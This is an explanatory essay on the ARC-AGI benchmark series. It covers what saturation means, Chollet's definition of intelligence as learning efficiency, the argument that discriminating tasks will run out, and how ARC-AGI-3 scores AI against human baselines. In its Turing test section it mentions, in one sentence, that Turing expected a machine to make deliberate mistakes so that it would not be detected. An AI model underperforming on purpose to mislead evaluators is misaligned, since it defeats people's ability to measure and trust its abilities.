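# Benchmark saturation near human level: measuring a vanishing gap in learning efficiency between humans and AI

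## Benchmarks, saturation and learning efficiency

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Most benchmarks test what a system already knows or can do, such as answering chemistry exam questions or repairing faulty software. Fewer test how quickly a system learns something new. The best known of these is ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a series of puzzles and small games that ordinary people can solve in minutes but that AI systems mostly could not solve when each version launched. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, publishes the later ones. The series depends on people doing better than AI systems at these tasks, so it loses its purpose if that gap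 disappears.

### What "saturated" can mean

The maximum score on a benchmark is usually 100%, but the practical ceiling may be lower because answer keys contain mistakes, and a system loses the point when its correct answer doesn't match the key. Nobody knows the practical ceiling in advance, so *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, uses the best score any model has reached as a proxy.

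Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it has stopped being informative, but they disagree about the criteria. Some mean that AI systems score about as well as people, while others mean that scores are close to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues require that the top models be statistically indistinguishable from one another and near the ceiling. They deliberately leave out human scores, partly because good human data are often missing and partly because models that have all passed human level may still differ measurably. If the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

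The ARC-AGI series shows how much these meanings can differ. *ARC AGI 2*, the public repository for the second version, gives an average human score of 66% on its 120 public evaluation tasks. Yet ARC Prize included only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. "Human level" could therefore mean 66%, the average person's score, or 100%, the score of the testers taken together. An AI system that scores 66% matches the average test-taker but still fails about a third of the tasks, so a better system could score much higher.

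On the third version, by contrast, four leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at its release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game had been completed by at least two of ten human testers. The scores gave almost no basis for ranking the four models, but they separated AI from people about as sharply as a test can.

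"Saturated" is ambiguous, because it can mean that a benchmark no longer separates AI systems from one another or that it no longer separates them from people. The second meaning matters for ARC-AGI. Near-human and near-maximum scores are both evidence of this kind of saturation, but neither proves it, because similar total scores can hide different results on individual tasks. A system might match the human average by solving tasks that most people find hard while failing some that nearly everyone finds easy. Each easy task it failed would still be discriminating, meaning that ordinary people can do it or learn to, while the AI system cannot or learns much less efficiently.

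### Having a skill and acquiring one

Suppose two people play a card game that one has played every week for twenty years and the other learned that evening. The experienced player will probably win, but the result measures skill, not how fast each player learns. To compare their learning speed, they would have to play a game that is new to both, and someone would have to count how many hands each needs before playing it sensibly.

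Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, based his account of intelligence on this distinction between skill and learning ability. A person's skill is a fair indication of their ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using general mental faculties and a limited number of hours. The same inference fails for machines, because a developer can write chess knowledge into a program or let it play more games than a person could in many lifetimes. The resulting program may play superbly and do nothing else. ARC Prize's overview of its benchmarks, *ARC-AGI Series*, describes this as "buying" skill with prior knowledge or training data.

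Chollet accordingly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows about the tasks before it meets them. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system has already seen. If two systems become equally good at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Under this definition, a system's intelligence is always relative to a specified range of tasks. Chollet also gives the definition a mathematical form.

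ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in similar terms, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines it more demandingly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls the difference between current AI and that standard the "residual gap", and the stated purpose of the ARC-AGI series is to measure this gap.

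ARC Prize contrasts its definition of AGI with a popular one, which is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A system trained on enormous quantities of office work might do most office jobs well yet need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar one. It would meet the economic definition, or come close, but fail ARC Prize's. An employer might not care about the shortfall, but anyone who wants to know how the system will handle problems its developers did not foresee has good reason to care.

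### Core knowledge

If efficiency is skill gained for the knowledge and experience spent, a fair comparison needs learners who start from roughly the same knowledge. The ARC-AGI designers try to secure this by relying only on "core knowledge", a term from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke for the mental building blocks that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four:

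- Objects: things hold together, persist, collide and can pass behind one another.
- Basic geometry and topology: symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, connection, holes.
- Simple physics: things fall, keep moving and bounce.
- Agents: some things act on purpose and pursue goals.

The same paper bans numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". ARC Prize explains the reason with the example of written English. A task in English would handicap AI systems that had not trained on large amounts of text and people who do not read English, for reasons unrelated to their ability to learn. Present-day language models would instead have an advantage on such a task, since they have trained on far more text than any person could read. The restriction therefore also prevents them from relying on stored knowledge instead of learning.

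### A grid puzzle and a game

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair. The solver then gets a new left grid and has to produce its partner. Grids have at most 30 cells a side and ten colours.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, the left grid shows an obstacle and the start of a diagonal line, and the right grid shows the line continuing until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. After two or three such pairs, most people understand the rule because the picture looks like a ball bouncing off a wall, and they can draw the path for a new arrangement. Another puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper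 puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds per task for the first version of the benchmark and about 300 seconds for the second, which kept the format but required several steps of reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and acts with a few keys or a pointer. The games have no instructions and no stated goal. The screen changes only in response to the player's moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

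In ls20, one of the public games, the player steers a small shape around a map with four arrow keys. The map has a goal that opens only when the player carries a matching symbol, and the player's symbol does not match at first. Stepping on a switch elsewhere on the map changes the symbol, and the change appears in an icon on the far side of the screen. Once the symbols match, the player can walk to the goal and finish the level. A bar shows how many moves remain, and the level restarts if they run out.

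A newcomer has to discover all of this, most naturally by pressing an arrow, seeing what moves, walking to whatever looks odd and noticing that something across the screen has changed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) puts the human baseline for the opening level at about ten actions. That level is a deliberately easy tutorial, and in the foundation's own analysis random key-pressing has a 1 in 355 chance of completing it. Later levels add to the rules already learned. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the 2025 preview of the game, in which the second level introduced items that refill the move counter, the third made the symbol's colour matter as well as its shape, and the eighth showed the player only part of the map.

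In the grid puzzles, the solver sees all the evidence at once. In a game, the player has to find it by trying things, and each attempt uses a move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides a player's moves into exploration, which uncovers the rules, and execution, which applies them. A good learner needs few exploration moves. The foundation compares only first runs, for both people and AI, because a player on a second run relies partly on memory.

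The games may draw on more than core knowledge. The shapes in ls20 are abstract, but a bar that shrinks with every move is familiar to any adult tester who has played video games. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a player's account of the preview games, jyesawtellrickson remarks that much of what makes them challenging happens automatically in the human brain. Some of that automatic processing may be innate, and some may come from years of looking at screens. The foundation asks its designers to avoid resemblance to existing games, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. No one has measured how much prior experience contributes to human performance on the games.

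### Public, semi-private and fully private tasks

A test of learning only works on tasks the learner has not seen, and tasks posted on the internet can end up in the next model's training data. ARC Prize therefore divides each version of its benchmark into sets with different degrees of secrecy.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Everyone | 400 | 1,000 | none |
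| Public evaluation or demonstration | Everyone | 400 | 120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Fully private | ARC Prize and a very small number of partners | 100 | 120 | 55 |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their developers' computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send it the tasks, and secrecy then depends on the developer. ARC Prize relies on agreements that the companies will retain no data, and on a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The fully private set is used in the foundation's public competition, where entrants submit programs that run offline, so the tasks never leave the testing environment.

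The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as considerably harder and deliberately different in their mechanics, and it excludes public-set scores from the official leaderboard. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the set is named.

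ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. Systems have had more chance to overfit to the public tasks, so a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This sign becomes less useful as systems improve, because the gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%.

### If the gap closes

So far, ARC Prize has responded to AI progress with new tasks. Chollet has argued that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can make any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Whether such tasks run out depends on the machines, but also on the designers, who might run out of ideas while differences remain. It is also unclear what a gap of a point or two means on 55 games when the human baseline for each game comes from ten testers at most. If the gap did close, it is unclear whether anyone could distinguish that from another benchmark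 becoming saturated.

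## The argument that discriminating tasks will run out

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), Chollet wrote that AGI would be here when making tasks that are easy for "regular humans" but hard for AI became "simply impossible". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had just scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI. Even with more computation, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, some of them very easy for people. Early trials also suggested that it would score below 30% on the unfinished ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%, so designers could evidently still build tests that people passed and AI failed.

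Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, later gave two definitions of AGI in an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. The first was the foundation's usual standard of matching human learning efficiency. The second, which he called "observational", was that AGI arrives when people run out of problems that they can solve and AI can't. The first describes the AI system and the second describes the people who write the tests, so one definition could be met without the other.

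### The argument in four steps

Neither Chollet nor Kamradt spells out why the two definitions should coincide. Three premises would be enough to connect them:

1. AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
2. If a system falls short of that standard anywhere, it falls short on some task that ordinary people find easy.
3. If such a task exists, designers who search for it will find it.
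4. Therefore, if designers go on searching and go on failing, the system has no shortfall and is AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether the argument needs premise 3 depends on what "impossible" means. If it means that no discriminating task exists, the argument works without premise 3, but nobody could ever observe that the condition had been met. If it means that capable people have tried and failed to make such a task, the condition is observable, but the argument needs premise 3 because inferring AGI from their failure depends on how well they searched.

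Premise 1 defines AGI, and many people define it differently. In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* noted that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who invented the term had both recently said AGI was already here. They may agree with Chollet about what the models could do and disagree only about what "AGI" means. The argument barely depends on the definition, because it also works with "a system that matches human learning efficiency" in place of "AGI".

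A more serious mismatch is that premise 1 concerns efficiency, while Chollet's criterion concerns difficulty. The high-budget run of o3 cost about $4,560 per task by ARC Prize's estimate, while the foundation had paid people about $5 per task, so o3 hadn't solved its puzzles as cheaply as a person. A system could therefore leave designers with no hard tasks to set and still be far less efficient than people. The mismatch disappears if a task also counts as discriminating when an AI system can learn it but does so much less efficiently than people, though using that definition requires deciding which resource to count.

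### Shortfalls that easy tasks might miss

The case for premise 2 is that complicated skills depend on simple ones. A system that is bad at working out unstated rules should have trouble with small puzzles that require it, and o3 did have trouble with some. But a system might have a shortfall that no easy task would reveal.

One possibility is that AI systems fall short of humans at slow learning. Kamradt's examples of what humans learn are speaking English, driving a car and riding a bike. Learning to speak English takes far longer than the roughly 20 minutes that *ARC-AGI-3* gives a tester for each game. A defender of premise 2 could reply that months of learning consist of many short lessons, so a shortfall over the months must show up in some lesson. But the shortfall in any one lesson might be too small to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person keeps 99.9% of a skill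 from one session to the next and an AI system keeps 99%. After one session they differ by less than one percentage point. After 100 sessions without correction, the person still has about 90% of the skill and the AI system about 37%.

Open-ended discovery, which ARC Prize has described as something only humans can do, is a harder case. Few people ever make a scientific discovery, so an AI system that lacked only this ability might match people on every task that ordinary people find easy, which would make premise 2 false. The premise could still hold if discovery uses an ability that everyone exercises on a small scale, such as when inventing a new rule for a playground game, because designers could build an easy task around that ability. The argument depends on whether discovery works this way, which is an open question in psychology.

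### Whether designers would find the task

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that designers who search for a discriminating task will find it. This premise looked safe in 2025. Chollet had predicted that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays ARC Prize's finding that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored no higher than 3% at either low or medium effort. That version differed from the one tested in December. The designers had known where to look, but the gap was very wide at the time, so their success is weak evidence that they could find a narrow one.

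Designers look for new tasks partly by studying old failures. After testing o3, the foundation published the model's attempts and asked the public to examine the puzzles o3 had failed and say which features they would target to make new puzzles harder for it. When a system solves every task in the set, it leaves no failures to study, so designers lose their best clue to any weaknesses it has elsewhere. The search for new tasks therefore gets harder as scores approach 100%, partly for a reason unrelated to the size of the remaining gap.

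Without failures to study, designers have to rely on theories about what is difficult for AI, and these can be wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and preserves its notes or memory between moves. In a run with the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation now describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, generally needs about as many moves as a person. Designers who had kept making games to expose wasted moves would have been targeting a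 weakness that leading models generally don't show in games they understand.

The search is also expensive and narrow. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt says the foundation had to hire eleven game developers to make ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. Every game also has to be short, playable on a screen and possible to score automatically. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Even if designers ran out of discriminating games of this kind, they might still find discriminating tasks that involve dealing with other people or working with one's hands.

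Kamradt's wording helps a little, because he counts a problem found by "humanity in general" as well as one found by ARC Prize, and thousands of people with different hunches are more likely to find a weakness than one team is. But nobody records how hard they have looked.

A weaker version of premise 3 is easier to defend. If many people search for discriminating tasks for a long time in different ways and find none, any that remain are probably rare or of a kind nobody tried. That would be an important finding about an AI system, but it would not establish parity.

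### Refuting parity and proving it

The claim that AI has reached parity with humans covers every task that people can learn. One discriminating task is therefore enough to refute it, but no finite list of passed tasks can prove it. Similarly, opening a hundred doors with a key doesn't prove that the key opens every door in a building while others remain untried.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, drew the same distinction in Push to Talk when no leading model had yet reached 1%. He said that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not mean that AGI had arrived, but that while the benchmark stood unsolved, people could be very confident that it had not. In the same article, Kamradt said that the foundation makes a "falsifiable claim" that we don't have AGI because humans can do these problems and AI cannot. A benchmark score can falsify only part of this claim. Astra's results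 showed that AI could do the problems, at least with the favourable harness. This removed a piece of evidence that we don't have AGI, but that conclusion could still be true.

The reactions to Astra mostly respected this difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes the judgement that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is a claim only about the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

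Passing a benchmark is evidence against a shortfall whenever a system with a shortfall would have been more likely to fail than a system without one. The evidence is weaker the more easily a system with a shortfall could have passed anyway, for instance after training on thousands of similar puzzles. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* comes close to the mistake of treating a pass as no evidence at all when it denies that a human-level score on ARC-AGI-2 would be evidence of human-level general intelligence.

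An attempted refutation can also fail, because a convincing one needs a sound task that nearly everyone can complete. ARC-AGI-3 includes many games that six or more of ten testers finished, but also some that only two finished. An AI system that fails one of those harder games has done no worse than most people.

The oldest ARC benchmark shows that it can be hard to judge whether a task is sound. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores that runs to November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher. If the missing 1.5% comes from good puzzles that ordinary people solve, then a test designed in 2019 still shows that the strongest models fall short of human parity. It seems more likely that the puzzles are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, since the top scores from three companies are identical. Someone would have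 to examine the failed puzzles and test people on them to find out, because the scores alone are not enough to tell.

### The average gap and the largest gap

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an AI system does slightly better than people on almost all of them and much worse on a few.

| Tasks | People's success rate | AI's success rate | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 tasks | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
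| 5 tasks | 90% | 30% | −60 points |
| All 100 | 80.5% | 87% | +6.5 points |

The AI's average lead is (95 × 10 − 5 × 60) / 100 = 6.5 points. A journalist could truthfully report that AI had overtaken people on this benchmark. The AI would still fail Chollet's criterion, because the benchmark contains five tasks that people find easy and the AI usually gets wrong. It could do this badly on as many as 14 of the 100 tasks and still be ahead on average.

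Benchmarks report averages, but Chollet's criterion concerns the task on which the AI falls furthest behind. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI in a way that allows no exceptions (premise 1 above), but counts the benchmark as beaten when a system matches or exceeds human action efficiency "averaged across all private environments". A system could therefore beat the benchmark without meeting the paper's definition of AGI.

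A very high average limits how large a gap the test set can hide. No game in ARC-AGI-3 can score above 100%, so exceptional play in one game cannot offset failure in another. A score of 99.9% over 55 games leaves a total shortfall of 55 × 0.1 = 5.5 points. If the whole shortfall came from one game, that game would still have scored about 94%. At its maximum effort setting, Astra scored 98.6%, which leaves a shortfall of 77 points, enough to hide one game that the model mostly failed. At that same setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. It did not beat the baseline on the other 4%, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell whether it was one move behind or completely stuck.

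These limits apply only to the 55 games, whereas Chollet's criterion covers every task that ordinary people find easy, including tasks that nobody has made. An average over a test set can't be extended to all of those tasks unless the set is a representative sample, and ARC-AGI is deliberately unrepresentative. Its designers choose tasks that they expect AI to fail. This is a sensible way to look for the largest gap between people and AI, but it means that a low score exaggerates the average gap. The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but this didn't show that they learned everything a hundred times worse than people.

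### Moving goalposts

Some critics accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. They say it named a benchmark after AGI, then, when a model did well on it, denied that the model was AGI and announced a harder test. The complaint came up after o3's results. In September 2026, an anonymous forum commenter, intenex, asked people who resist calling Astra AGI what it would still have to achieve.

The dates support the foundation. ARC Prize said in its report on o3 that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test" for AGI and that it had been repeating this all year. It had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, long before o3 existed. Months before Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, Donkers warned against equating saturation of that benchmark with AGI. But the foundation also encouraged the misunderstanding. Semafor reported that the foundation had presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn when true AGI arrived, so a reader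 could easily assume that a passing score meant it had.

*ARC-AGI-3* answers the complaint by calling the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target". The gap moves because AI improves while the human standard stays fixed. Under Chollet's criterion, the search continues by replacing a solved test with a new one.

This reply works only while the new tasks remain easy for ordinary people. Kamradt's definition is looser than Chollet's here, since it mentions problems that "humans can do", and some humans can do research mathematics. After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people can't improve AI systems. Tests of such abilities might be valuable, but they wouldn't test AI on things ordinary people find easy, so adopting them really would move the goalposts.

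The critics are also right that Chollet did not say how many designers must fail, or for how long, before making new tasks counts as impossible. Anyone who believes in a remaining gap can therefore always ask for one more test.

### Human strengths as the yardstick

Another complaint is that the criterion is rigged in favour of people, because designers pick tasks that people do well and machines do badly. Someone could as easily pick the opposite kind of task, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers in a second, and conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

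ARC Prize defends the choice by arguing that the human mind is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Kamradt's defence is more practical. He told Scientific American that he already knew o3 could do many things better than he could, and he wanted to know what it still lacked. A one-sided test is reasonable for that purpose, provided that nobody reads a failure as proof that the AI is less capable overall.

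Because Chollet's criterion is one-sided, an AI system that met it would already be well beyond human level in many other respects. It would be at least as good as people at everything they learn easily, and it would keep its advantages in memory, speed and breadth of knowledge.

It might also have changed the world before then. In July 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto contrasted two results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. OpenAI said that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" another of its models, meaning that it had carried out the later stages of that model's training by itself. Yet Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games Alberto thought most readers could beat fairly easily. This combination did not last long, since Astra's scores came two months later, but it shows that an AI can be very powerful while still failing at easy tasks.

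ARC Prize would not dispute this. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, wherever a model has enough knowledge of a field and a reliable way to check its answers, even without human-level learning. So the objection counts against using the criterion as a warning of powerful AI, but not against using it to define human-level learning. A government that waited for discriminating tasks to run out before preparing for powerful AI could be years late.

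### Turing's interrogator

Chollet's criterion resembles one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator can't reliably identify it. Like Chollet, Turing replaced a question about the nature of intelligence with a question about whether someone looking for a difference can find one.

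Turing's test has the same weakness as premise 3, because the outcome depends on who is searching for the difference. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A skilled interrogator with a whole day would be much harder to fool. Two commenters in the replies to intenex could both be right if they had different interrogators in mind. One said that AGI would have to pass the Turing test, and the other answered that language models had been passing it since about GPT-4.5 and asked which version was meant.

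A skilled interrogator in a Turing test might set a discriminating task in the ARC style, such as making up a card game, explaining half the rules and counting how many rounds each player needs to work out the rest. Chollet's criterion is roughly a Turing test with no time limit in which every benchmark designer in the world is the interrogator. However, his criterion counts only tasks on which the machine does worse than humans, whereas Turing's interrogator can use any difference. A machine that did arithmetic too well would be caught, so Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes.

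The two tests also differ in which result is more informative. Turing conceded that a machine might fail his game because it thought very differently from a person, so he considered success significant and failure weak evidence. Chollet's criterion concerns parity with humans, so a single sound failure is decisive, while success is convincing only to the extent that people have searched thoroughly for tasks the machine would fail. Turing's interrogator can adjust each question to the last answer, but benchmark designers have to invent a task, build it and try it out on people before they learn whether the machine fails it, and a new machine may have appeared by then.

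## How ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI against a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 compares an AI system with people using a single percentage, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). A system gets 100% if it finishes every game in about as few moves as the human baseline, and 0% if it never finishes a level. The meaning of a score near 100% depends on the people whose moves set the baseline and on the formula, which treats taking slightly more moves than the baseline very differently from taking slightly fewer.

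### From moves to a percentage

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the calculation, which goes as follows:

1. For each level the AI completes, count its moves. A move is any command that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls between moves cost nothing.
2. Divide the human baseline for that level by the AI's count. An AI that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 has an efficiency of 0.5.
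3. Square the result. An efficiency of 0.5 becomes 0.25, or 25%.
4. If the squared result is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15.
5. Average the levels of each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero.
6. Cap the game score at the completed levels' share of the total weight. An AI that completes four levels out of five can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 10/15, or 66.7%.
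7. Average the scores of all the games.

If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the AI's count, the level score is therefore min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

ARC Prize describes the cap in step 4 inconsistently. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits the ratio *h*/*a* and then squares it. This order made no difference at launch, when the limit was 1.0, but ARC Prize has since raised the limit to 1.15. Taken literally, the formula would now allow 132% on a level, because 1.15 squared is 1.3225. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and the scoring documentation also allows a level "at most 1.15", so 115% is the safer reading. No game can score above 100% under either reading, so the difference affects only how far a lead on one level can make up for a deficit on another.

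ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 moves and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used total moves, slight inefficiency on level 6 would outweigh anything that happened on level 1. But scoring levels separately makes the score on short levels very sensitive to each extra move. On a level with a baseline of 5 moves, one extra move lowers the score to (5/6)², or 69%. On a level with a baseline of 50, it lowers the score by about four points. The weights reduce this problem when the short levels come early, but they also reduce the credit for the easy opening levels.

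### A worked example

Suppose an AI system completes all five levels of a game.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Efficiency | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 64% | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |
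| Total | 115 | 150 | | | 15 | 10.92 |

The game score is 10.92/15, or 72.8%. The AI matched the baseline on three levels and took 35 extra moves on the other two. Level 4 lowered the score by 20 percentage points. Without squaring, the same play would have scored 82.7%. If the AI had got stuck on the last level, its score would have been 5.92/15, or 39.5%.

The paper uses five levels in its illustration, but its design rules require at least six, and the public games have six to ten. The last level carries 29% of the weight in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level game.

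### Just above and just below parity

The formula treats performance above the human baseline differently from performance below it. As the table shows, the launch rules cap each level's score at 100%, and the current rules cap it at 115%.

| AI's moves compared with the baseline | Score, launch rules | Score, current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many on every level | 100% | 100% |
| 10% fewer on every level | 100% | 100% |
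| Equal on every level | 100% | 100% |
| 20% fewer on half the levels by weight, 20% more on the rest | 85% | 92% |
| 10% more on every level | 83% | 83% |
| Twice as many on every level | 25% | 25% |

An AI that needs 10% more moves than the baseline on every level loses about 17 points, while one that needs 10% fewer gains nothing. *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous critique, objects that this prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. The objection is correct, because RHAE can show an AI catching up with people but not how far ahead of them it gets. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% in September 2026 could reflect a narrow lead over the baseline or an enormous one.

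The fourth row shows that an AI can match the baseline on average and still score below 100%, because it gains less on levels where it beats the baseline than it loses on levels where it falls short. At launch, a critic who posts as scaling01 complained that an AI performing at human level would score below 100% by design. Under the launch rules, this was true of any such AI whose efficiency varied from level to level. The higher cap roughly halves the shortfall in this example.

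The cap also lets an AI reach 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. An AI gets the maximum of 115% on a level by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. If it does this on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a post ARC Prize released with recordings from its human tests, says a 100% score means that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level, which isn't quite true under the current rules.

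### Who the testers were

ARC Prize tested people in person in San Francisco. Participants spent 90 minutes playing games they had never seen. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, they received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for every game they finished. They could play each game only once and couldn't return to a completed level, but they could restart their current level. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

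The paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games, totaling about 428 hours of play. ARC Prize's post on the study lists 458 participants. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, which might explain the difference of 28 people, but this is a guess.

An attempt counted only if it included more than 30 actions, so anyone who gave up sooner isn't recorded as a failure. Together with the excluded sessions, this probably makes people look somewhat better at the games than they were. Both rules are reasonable, because a person who clicks twice and leaves hasn't really tried, but AI runs aren't excluded for an apparent lack of effort.

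scaling01 also objected that ARC Prize's "regular people" had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet answered in a Hacker News discussion of the launch, *ARC-AGI-3*, that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed and that ARC Prize hadn't tested Stanford graduate students. He contrasted this with the many AI benchmarks that use people with doctorates as their baseline. ARC Prize also reports that it never mentioned AI testing to participants, and that they varied in age, education, income and occupation. They were still people near San Francisco who were free for a paid session on a weekday. They may have been better or worse at unfamiliar games than the average adult.

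### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's best-known claim about ARC-AGI-3 is that humans can solve 100% of the games. A game counted as solvable if at least two of about ten testers finished it, and ARC Prize revised or left out any candidate that fell short. The figure would therefore have been 100% even if the testers had been much worse at the games, as long as enough games met this criterion.

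The threshold is also fairly easy to pass by chance. Suppose only one person in ten could finish a game. The probability that at least two of ten testers would finish it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. When designers test hundreds of candidate games, some that most people can't finish will pass.

In the recordings ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80 and two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. ARC Prize states in the same post that "typically five or more" people beat each game, which is true of 16 of the public games.

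Players who did not finish a game often still got far. In bp35, the ten best runs all completed at least six of the nine levels. Many others gave up early, with the median unsuccessful attempt lasting 5.9 minutes even though players had at least 20. Players earned $5 for each game they finished and had 90 minutes to play, so it made sense to leave a hard game for an easier one. The 42% figure therefore probably underestimates what people could do if they persisted.

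The first ARC benchmark shows the same gap between what at least one person can solve and what people usually solve. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people recruited online on all 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles, but for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post on the second version, discusses why only two to five people out of nine found the intended solution.

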